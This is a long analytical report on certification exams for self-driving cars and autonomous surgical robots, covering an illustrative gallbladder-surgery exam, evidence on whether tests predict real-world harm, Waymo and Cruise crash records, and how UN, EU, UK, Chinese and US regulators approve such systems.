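Waymo's cars drive millions of uneventful miles, and the company knows almost at once whether a car has crashed. Surgery has many ordinary cases too, and Yee and colleagues cite about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. But a surgeon made every movement in those procedures, so while they could serve as training data, they don't show how a learned robot would perform on its own. A robot performing four operations every working day would take a year to reach 1,000.

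Records of operations are also limited. A da Vinci logs how its instruments move, but hand-held instruments leave only a video, and surgeons used them in three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US hospital sample from 2012 to 2019. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that most surgical datasets come from before or after the operation, and that the few data from during it are mainly camera views. Each recording also needs a link to the patient's later health, because a patient may go home before anyone notices a problem such as a bile leak.

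An ordinary case is also harder to define. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 article, compares anatomy to the road and everything around it, and attributes most of the difficulty in automating surgery to anatomy. Organs vary between people, shift with each breath, change shape under the instruments and can look much like their neighbours. A robotaxi can map its streets beforehand and drive them every day, while a surgeon usually operates on a given patient's gallbladder only once.

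### Rescues

The supervising surgeon protects the patient and, in doing so, hides the robot's mistakes. Suppose that a robot moves to clip the wrong structure in 2% of operations, and that the surgeon stops it 95% of the time. It would then injure 0.1% of patients, a third of the 0.3% rate for human surgeons mentioned earlier. Anyone who counted only injuries would think it safer than a surgeon, yet without supervision it would injure 2%. (The robot's numbers are invented.)

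In the rabbit experiment, all four animals survived the week of observation, including the one whose operation the team finished by hand. Survival was the right measure of whether the supervision worked, but it did not distinguish the robot's three successes from its failure.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a test in which a veterinarian operated on a pig's gallbladder through a robot. The system stalled for 3.7 minutes and needed a software restart. The researchers reasonably left the stall out of their analysis of hand movements because it would have distorted that analysis. In an exam, however, a stall during an operation is a result, and the examiner should record it along with every takeover, restart and correction.

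Counting takeovers has the same weakness as counting disengagements in driving, because a nervous surgeon will intervene more often than a relaxed one. Independent surgeons could review the video of each takeover and judge whether the robot was about to do harm, but they would be guessing about movements that never happened. A better method is to have both the supervisor and the robot identify the structure before each clip or cut. The supervisor marks it on the screen first, because a surgeon who has seen a confident label may go along with it. The robot then shows its own mark and names the structure. If the robot and supervisor disagree, the robot waits, and an expert panel decides later who was right. Each operation then yields several scored decisions, and a wrong one counts against the robot even when nobody gets hurt.

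### An illustrative exam for gallbladder removal

The exam below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no official exam like it exists. It is for a robot that would dissect, clip, cut and detach the gallbladder under a surgeon's supervision.

The developer first declares the scope, which here covers planned operations on adults with gallstones and excludes cases with acute inflammation or earlier surgery in the same area. The developer also specifies the robot model, the instruments, the software version and who performs each of the four functions. The surgeon inserts the instruments and must approve every clip. The examiner then locks the software and runs six tests.

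| Test | What happens | The robot fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | It marks the duct, the artery and its intended clips in 600 recorded operations from 12 new hospitals, or declines | It places even one clip mark on the wrong structure |
| Complications | It operates on 60 pig organs and cadavers with pumped blood, each with one planted problem | It causes more damage than surgeons with matched specimens |
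| Refusals | It faces 100 situations, half of them unsafe to continue | It continues in any unsafe one, or stops in more than five safe ones |
| Handover | A surgeon takes over 40 times at random moments, sometimes during bleeding | The surgeon lacks full control within five seconds, or the robot releases a vessel it was holding shut |
| Live animals | It operates on 12 pigs, which veterinarians monitor for two weeks | It injures a bile duct or needs a rescue from serious harm |
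| First patients | It operates on 100 patients under supervision | It triggers a stopping rule |

The anatomy test follows what surgeons call the critical view of safety. Before clipping anything, surgeons clear away fat and scar tissue, separate the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that only two structures enter the gallbladder. The recordings should include short ducts, extra arteries and ducts that lie against the common bile duct. Three surgeons label each recording, using X-rays of the bile ducts if the hospital took them. A result with no errors would rule out, at 95% confidence, error rates above about 0.5% for that mix of cases. But human surgeons did the dissection in the recordings, and a robot that dissects badly will create other confusing views. The later tests therefore also require the robot to expose the anatomy itself.

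Planted complications might include a clip that slips off the artery, a tear that spills bile, smoke on the lens or an instrument that stops responding. The examiner picks the problem and its timing at random and adds artificial breathing movement to some specimens. Afterwards, an inspector checks the clips, tests the duct for leaks and looks for burns, without knowing whether a robot or a person operated.

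The refusal test includes patients outside the declared scope, a third structure where there should be two, and faults in the robot itself. In an October 2026 experiment, an AI agent encountered such a fault while controlling a motorised rig to inject a gene therapy into a mouse's brain. It calculated a target at 34 mm, beyond the rig's 30 mm range, and refused to continue even after the team reset the reference point and asked it to try again. The cause was a calibration error (NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*). A human surgeon had opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved each irreversible step.

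Another model in the same experiment completed a practice run but declined the live procedure, on the grounds that an interruption could leave a needle in the animal's brain. Interrupting a gallbladder removal could also be dangerous, so the exam should present some of the unsafe situations before the first cut and others after it, when the right response is to control the bleeding, hold still and call the surgeon. Even 50 correct refusals would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so the examiner should keep scoring refusals during the patient stage.

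In the handover test, the surgeon takes control without warning in half the cases, and in the other half the robot must request the takeover. The robot must also report what it has clipped so far. The examiner should also test handovers from the surgeon to the robot, since the fourth rabbit operation failed just as the robot received control.

In the first 20 patients, the robot only marks structures while the surgeon operates. It then detaches gallbladders from the liver after the surgeon has done the clipping, and clips ducts only in the final group. The trial stops if a bile duct is injured during a step the robot performs, or if the robot twice proposes to clip or cut the wrong structure, even if the surgeon prevents both errors. If the robot makes such a proposal in 3% of operations, the second rule has about an 81% chance of stopping the trial within 100 patients. At a rate of 0.3%,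 the chance is about 4%. A stopped trial resumes only after an outside review, and the robot must repeat the earlier tests after a software change.

### The CRAB-H proposal

*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from November, proposes a certification method for healthcare robots in general. The method would certify a robot for a task, such as moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, instead of giving it an overall score. A "Task Requirement Profile" lists the abilities the task needs and the level required for each. The robot has to meet the level for every critical ability, as in the illustrative exam above.

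Eide and Holt's worked example is the wheelchair transfer, and they tested no robot. The profile requires at least 20 complete transfers to test force control, 15 simulated losses of balance for fall detection and 30 scenarios for recognising distress. They acknowledge that this proves little, since by their calculation a robot that caught all 15 losses of balance could still miss about 19% of future ones. They treat the numbers as a minimum for a pilot and want monitoring to continue afterwards.

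Eide and Holt's method leaves an ability out of the certificate if independent evaluators cannot agree on how to score it. This would be useful in surgery, where the hospital would then have to manage that ability with rules and human supervision. Judging whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough could be such an ability, because experts sometimes disagree. The evidence for the method is still weak. Eide and Holt derived their list of abilities partly from an unpublished collection of accidents. They first present the evaluators' agreement score in their example as hypothetical, but later say that it came from a pilot study.

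They also have a commercial interest, which they declare in the draft. Both are at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems and could profit if hospitals adopted the method. Someone without a stake in the method should therefore run the first trials.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, September 2026) describes a larger scheme that includes CRAB-H as one layer. In an example for a care institution, a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Hours are a poor unit for surgery, where the dangerous part may last a few seconds, so an examiner would do better to count clips and cuts. The scheme also has a fixed emergency sequence that includes withdrawing to a safe position, which would be a mistake for a robot holding a bleeding vessel shut.

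For now, the scheme could not license the robot in the illustration. However well a robot does in its tests, the scheme allows it only to assist with clinical actions inside or on the body, as the clinician's instrument and under continuous supervision.

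## Do exam results predict what happens on the road and in the operating room?

An exam has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict performance in practice. Nobody has measured this for an exam of a machine learning system that drives or performs surgery. Researchers have measured it for people by following tens of thousands of new drivers after their tests and by comparing ratings of surgeons with their patients' outcomes.

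### New drivers

Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, matched the test records of 29,559 British drivers, all of whom had passed, with the accidents they reported in their first six months. The number of minor faults on the test was unrelated to accidents among men and only weakly related among women. But drivers with many faults also drove less, especially at night. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, the researchers found that drivers with more faults had more accidents. A nervous new driver may choose to stay at home on a wet night, but a company whose car barely passed its exam has reason to run it all day unless the licence limits its use.

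The same paper describes 366 learners who took the test twice within a few days. Only 64% got the same result both times, and two unrelated tests with these pass rates would have agreed about 52% of the time. Examiners who sat in the same car agreed closely, so most of the inconsistency probably came from learners who drove well enough to pass on some days but not others. A learner who averages one serious fault per test has a 37% chance of making none. Because one test result barely predicts the next, it can't predict crashes well either. A longer exam would reduce this problem for a machine.

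Several later studies compared test results with crashes. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing*, studied a Queensland test that uses video clips of traffic. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) covered 16,914 drivers in Ohio who drove a simulator when they applied for a licence.

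| Place | Comparison | Difference in crash risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Failed the road test at least four times, against passed first time | 79% higher (20% to 165%) |
| New South Wales | Failed the hazard test at least twice, against passed first time | 83% higher (27% to 163%) |
| Queensland | Failed the hazard test, against passed | 25% higher (6% to 48%) |
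| Ohio | Best group on the simulator, against average | 10% lower (6% to 13%) |
| Ohio | Worst group on the simulator, against average | 11% higher (1% to 22%) |

The largest differences in crash risk involve very few drivers. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (National Academies, 2025) cites the New South Wales research as showing that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts. If that is correct, those who failed four times made up less than 3% of drivers and had at most about 5% of the crashes. In Ohio, being licensed at 18 was associated with a 16% higher crash risk than average, a larger increase than for drivers in the worst simulator group. All the Ohio drivers later passed the state exam, according to CHOP, the children's hospital behind the study. The Annenberg Public Policy Center discloses that one of the researchers has an ownership interest in the simulator company.

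It is also hard to guess which parts of a driving test will predict later risk. In a trial with 1,512 learners in Washington State, the National Academies' researchers found that trouble with parallel parking or parking on a hill was associated with a 33% higher chance of being classified as a high-risk driver. Faults in lane control and speed at intersections, which look far more dangerous, were associated with a 29% higher chance. The outcome was a risk category, not crashes. Maycock and Forsyth (1997), in *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers*, looked at accidents over three years and found that they were associated with errors of awareness and anticipation on the test. British men pass the practical test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions afterwards, according to TRL's *Equality in the driving test*.

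These results may understate how useful an exam can be for machines. Most people who take a driving test are nearly competent, so the test has few differences in skill to detect, and much of the remaining variation is luck. Driving systems vary far more in skill. In Mcity's simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as a human, and almost any sensible test would detect a difference of that size. An exam would be less useful for choosing between two good robotaxis, which would be more like choosing between two learners who both passed.

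Baughan and Sexton also suggest that the test may help mainly by making learners practise beforehand. The National Academies found little evidence that American tests have this effect. An exam for machines could still help by pushing companies to fix weaknesses before launch, even if the final scores predicted nothing.

### Surgeons on video

The evidence for surgeons is stronger but comes from far fewer people. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for one video each of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with an audited registry of 10,343 patients.

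| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |

No driving test in the table above separates people nearly as well as these surgical ratings. The raters watched surgeons do the job, and the researchers counted complications from that same job. But each quarter contains only five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could change the figures a lot. The surgeons also volunteered and picked their own videos. The top group operated more often, so the rating may partly reflect practice or an experienced team.

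A letter to the same journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery. It didn't hold for sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation on the same organ. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, compared 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their patients' complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated group of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group.

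In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) had 25 surgeons rated on the same operation whose outcomes were measured. The ratings still did not correlate with overall complications, which is consistent with skill mattering less in an easy operation. However, the better-rated surgeons had fewer reoperations (0.24% against 0.92%) and less bleeding.

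The link between surgeons' skill ratings and patients' results also depends on the outcome measured. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016), patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67% of their excess weight a year after gastric bypass, compared with 68.5% for patients of the worst-rated (Medical Xpress, 2016). In robot-assisted kidney surgery, *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* linked higher ratings to lower rates of heavy bleeding, readmission and cancer at the edge of the removed tissue.

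Even for people, a rating on one type of operation did little to predict performance on another. Examiners should therefore license a robot trained by machine learning for one type of operation at a time.

### Medical AI that passed the exam

Large language models show the clearest gap so far between exam results and practice. In a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

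When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. These users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

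The models in the trial gave advice in words, and the failure arose in the interaction between the software and its user. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel mostly avoids this problem, but it can arise with a surgical robot that proposes a clip for a surgeon to approve or a Level 3 car that asks its driver to take over. Exams for those systems need to include ordinary surgeons and drivers, working as they would on a normal day. The models in the trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may question their users better.

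### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes to police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below come from the published differences and percentages, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault.

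| Crash type | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | about 440 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The first row is based on three events, but even if the true average were nearly nine events, the reduction would be about 85%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. It also leaves out freeways.

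The choice of benchmark affects the size of the advantage. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the 82% would be about 74%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But in insurance data that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021. Those newer cars still had human drivers, some of them drunk or distracted, and the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

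The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which found the 68% reduction in crashes mentioned earlier over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of each crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Both analyses find fewer crashes overall and a large drop in injuries, so Waymo's research methods probably don't explain the advantage. Koopman's separate complaint to Infobae is that a company-wide average plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

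### Did any test forecast it?

No published pre-deployment score predicted these rates. Waymo published only that its software had passed the comparison with its always-attentive reference driver. Even the scores would not give a crash rate, because Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive in that attentive state, so the reference driver has no crash rate to compare with. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo also keeps making its targets stricter, so the pass mark changes over time.

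Waymo's collision test leaves out rear impacts. Front-to-rear crashes, which include them, are now the company's largest group of injury crashes, accounting for 88 of roughly 180. Waymo's improvement on human drivers is also smallest for this group, at 48%. A perfect score on the test would have been little help in predicting about half of the company's remaining injury crashes.

The closest thing to a forecast is a Waymo study that tested the company's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Later results on the road went in the same direction. But reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't include those that only a machine would cause, such as by driving into a flood.

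Waymo's early crash rate on the road was a better predictor, though it was about twice the later rate. In the first 71.1 million driverless miles, the company counted 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. Over the next 200 million miles, the rate was about 0.23 per million, based on the published totals. A forecast from the early rate would have erred on the cautious side in this case. The cars improved, or the mix of roads and cities changed, or both.

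A record of supervised driving is weaker evidence. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver in California crashed about as often as Uber drivers did. Without safety drivers, Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark and Cruise's was significantly higher. These driverless rates are based on few miles, about a million for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. An ordinary average crash rate under supervision is therefore compatible with very different driverless rates, but the supervised average pools many companies, so it doesn't show what Cruise's own supervised record would have predicted.

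### What a test would have needed to catch Cruise's failure

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Engineers from Exponent, a firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic, so the car drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The car's cameras had briefly detected her legs, but the software lost track of her.

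Most of the tests described so far would have missed this, however many cases they contained, because they stop too early. Mcity's simulated laps end when the car crashes, and its Behavioral Competency Test excludes unavoidable collisions. An examiner needs those cases to see what a car does after it has hit someone.

An examiner could have tested for this failure by staging an unavoidable collision with a soft dummy, leaving the dummy partly under the car and out of view of most sensors, and watching for another minute or two. The examiner would not have needed to foresee a second driver throwing a pedestrian sideways. The car would pass if it stayed still and called for help. The exam should also include cases where moving is the right choice, such as a light scrape that leaves the car on a railway crossing. Otherwise, a developer could pass by programming the car never to move after any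 contact.

Crash counts would not have shown the problem either, because the collision with the pedestrian would count as one crash whether the car stayed put or drove on. Cruise's higher crash rate was a warning about its cars in general, but it gave no specific reason to examine what they did after an impact.

### Injury reports about a surgical navigation system

In surgery, the best-known reports of harm concern navigation software such as TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in roughly the three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were reportedly injured between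 late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. The company said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Reuters could not establish whether the AI had played a part.

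The company is right about the limits of such reports, but those limits don't show that the product is safe. Calculating a rate requires the number of operations, which the FDA's database does not record. The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but if surgeons also used TruDi about nine times as often, the rate per operation stayed about the same. The number of reports is also unreliable, because many surgeons never report a problem, several people may report the same one, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt new reports about old operations.

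Establishing the cause of an injury is even harder, because surgeons sometimes damage arteries or puncture the base of the skull in sinus operations without any navigation system. When the display was wrong, the fault could lie in the learned software, the sensors that track the instrument, or how the staff aligned the scan with the patient's head. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need each operation's logs and software version, a record of whether the AI features were on, and data from comparable operations without those features.

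A test before release could have settled part of the question. An examiner can place an instrument at known points inside cadaver heads and measure the distance between its true position and the position displayed, with the old software and then the new. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If that is true, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as accurate and whether the other 20% were off by one millimetre or ten.

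### The study that is missing

No study has directly measured the predictive validity of certification exams for driving or surgical systems. To do so, researchers would need to give several systems the same exam, seal the scores before any system was deployed, and compare them with the harm each system later caused.

The main obstacle to checking whether exam results predict real harm is that a system that fails should not go into service. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier simulated test, estimated that Autoware crashes about 4.2 times per 1,000 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate. The Mcity test of 2026 estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. The two simulations agree fairly well, but no responsible regulator would let a fleet with such crash rates carry passengers to find out whether they are right.

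Leaving out candidates that failed also makes a good exam look less predictive than it is. Suppose exam scores and later safety have a correlation of 0.6 across all candidates, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If only the best-scoring quarter get licences, the correlation among licensed systems drops to about 0.35, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. Researchers would then need about 60 licensed systems for an 80% chance of detecting any relation, compared with about 20 if every candidate went into service. Only a handful of companies run driverless taxis, and no surgical system operates independently.

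Each fleet also has to drive enough miles to measure its crash rate precisely. If one fleet had injury crashes at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles and another at 1.0, each would need to drive about 120 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate rates for the others. Comparison is also harder because fleets operate in different cities and developers change the software after the exam.

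Queensland's hazard test suggests a way to avoid the selection problem. The drivers who took it already held provisional licences, so the researchers could follow those who did badly as well as those who did well. A regulator could similarly test systems that already operate with a safety driver, and keep following the ones that fail. The safety driver would prevent most of the harm, so researchers would have to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and those simulations might be inaccurate.

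Another way is to compare skills within a single system. If the exam predicts performance on the road, the lowest-scoring skills of a car that passes overall should later lead to the most crashes relative to human drivers. Waymo could try this now, because it already scores its software in dozens of groups of conflicts before each launch and publishes its crashes by type. If it gave the scores to an outside body before the next launch, researchers could check a year later whether the crashes followed the same ranking.

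## Do regulators require an exam, or something else?

No large car market yet allows driverless cars based on an exam alone. The EU, China and the new UN rules require a manufacturer to argue that its car is safe, and an outside authority then checks the argument, partly with tests. US federal law sets no standard for how a driverless car drives. Regulators treat surgical robots as medical devices, and many reach the market because they resemble an older device.

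### The exam and the safety case

Liu and McGuire argued in The Hill that the lack of a national performance test is the biggest barrier to wider use of automated vehicles. They want every company to face the same tests, roughly 50 on the road plus the Driving Intelligence Test. Companies could take them at any suitable site in the country and keep their software secret. Liu told Fortune (2024) that American regulation is "reactive". A common test would catch the worst systems before they hurt anyone, and outsiders could compare the results.

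But the proposal is less independent than a human driving test, because the industry could run the tests itself and manufacturers would then certify their own vehicles.

Koopman is the best-known supporter of requiring a safety case instead of an exam. In testimony to Kansas legislators, he described himself as the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, the 2020 safety standard for autonomous products (Koopman, 2022). UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a driving test or a pass mark.

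Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for school buses. In a safety case, it would break this into smaller claims: that the cameras recognise the buses, that the software applies the local law, that the car can stop in time, and that engineers will hear about any failure. Each claim needs evidence, such as the number of school buses in the training data, track results and records of how the company handled earlier complaints. An assessor can find a weakness without running a test, for example by discovering that the training data contained hardly any buses with flashing lights.

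Koopman mainly argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything that happens on the road. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric*, he points out that a normal road test does not include a blown tyre, failed brakes or another driver running a red light. Engineers make airliners safe through careful design, and they use flight tests to check that the design process worked, not to establish safety by themselves.

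The developer's conduct matters too, and no driving test can show whether a company will report its failures honestly. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Answers to questions from the US Senate, published on Newly Possible in 2026, call a company's trustworthiness the best available proxy for the safety of its technology, because measuring safety directly takes millions of miles of driving. But trustworthiness is much harder to score than braking, and an honest company can still build an unsafe car, such as one that drives into floods.

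Supporters of exams can reply that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. They can point to the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent these failures.

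Safety cases are also hard to compare. Two companies can divide up the hazards differently, choose different evidence and reach the same conclusion, each in a very long document. Results are easier to compare when both cars take the same test, such as stopping for a dummy at a set speed.

Koopman's side replies that people will think a pass proves more than it does. Few passengers, for instance, would guess how many crashes Mcity's "95% confidence" still allows. Audits can mislead people in the same way. After the UN vote, the motoring federation FIA warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the new rules did not definitively validate the technology.

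The two positions overlap. Koopman thinks a road test should be part of certification, and his 2018 framework with Michael Wagner included one. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks regulators in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) to confirm that a company has a comprehensive safety case and has validated its vehicle's performance by an accepted process.

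Using both an exam and an audit makes sense because they tend to miss different things. In a hypothetical case where an exam passes one unsafe system in five, an audit passes one in four, and their mistakes are independent, only one unsafe system in 20 passes both. The benefit shrinks if the examiner and the auditor work from the same list of hazards, because both will miss any hazard that isn't on it. Ideally, the examiner would pick test cases that could disprove claims in the safety case, and the auditor would ask why the company had not predicted each failure in the exam.

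### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

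A manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system, with procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. It also has to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and put the results into a safety case. The approval authority can run its own tests to confirm what the manufacturer reports. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules do not prescribe a single performance figure. Each manufacturer can interpret the "competent and careful" standard in its own way.

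Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Countries in that treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without a second assessment. This makes the lack of a fixed pass mark more serious, because a company could take its safety case to whichever authority it expected to be the most lenient. A short common exam would limit the harm, because every authority would at least have seen the car perform the same tasks.

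The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 treaty. The global technical regulation is meant for countries like these, which write its contents into their own law. Both countries voted for it, but the American vote does not by itself change what manufacturers must do in the United States.

### Type approval in the EU

European countries approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, which come closer to an exam than the UN rules do. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and reviews its safety argument. It then tests selected functions on a track, simulates faults in individual components and watches the car drive on real roads. Simulation can add to the physical tests but can't replace them.

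For some hazards the regulation sets numerical limits. The car must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, as long as the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is greater than

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the car's maximum braking (6 m/s²), *ρ* is the delay before it starts to brake (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a speed difference of 5 metres per second, this comes to 0.67 seconds, or a gap of about 3.3 metres.

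Mcity's test is harder at that speed difference. A gap of 3.3 metres requires braking of about 3.75 m/s², which Mcity grades as medium risk, so a car could fail all of Mcity's high-risk cases and still meet this EU limit. The comparison is rough because Mcity measures the gap when the other car starts to move sideways and the EU measures it once that car is 30 cm into the lane.

Fixed limits can also produce odd results. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the EU requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. By Waymo's figures, the car that hit the child in Santa Monica slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph, a drop of about 18 km/h, so it may have fallen short of this requirement. A car that approached at 50 km/h and hit the child at 30 km/h would have met it, even though the impact energy would have been more than nine times as high. A limit on impact speed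 would favor the car that approached slowly.

The regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can justify another measure. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. The EU allows only 1,500 registrations of each such vehicle type per year, and 1,500 cars driving day and night would need more than two years to accumulate those hours. So the manufacturer has to argue that it will meet the target, and the authority has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

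In March 2026 the European Commission took a step towards lifting the cap for cars that park themselves. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains something very like a driving test for them. The examiner takes the smallest object that the system should detect, places it behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space, and checks that the car stops. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria. An exam suits this task better than most, because the car goes no faster than 30 km/h in a limited area and can nearly always stop safely.

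### Britain and China

The "self-driving test" in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a legal definition, not an exam. A vehicle meets it if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The government decides whether a vehicle qualifies, using safety principles based on the standard of a careful and competent driver. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Ministers plan to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

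China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and goods vehicles, but not automatic parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. According to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, approval involves a review of the company, an audit of its safety dossier, and confirmatory tests by a third party in simulation, on a track and on the road.

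Of these systems, China's is the closest to a compulsory exam with an outside examiner, because of its third-party tests. These are in addition to the audit, so a company can't pass on its test-day driving alone. The tests' difficulty will depend on companion standards that set out the test methods.

### The United States

NHTSA sets federal standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates when it suspects otherwise. None of the standards covers how well software drives.

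In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to run a commercial taxi service with vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox needed an exemption from parts of eight standards, and it can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency said that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption. NHTSA could ask whether the vehicle stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but it could not set a pass mark for how well the software decides when to stop.

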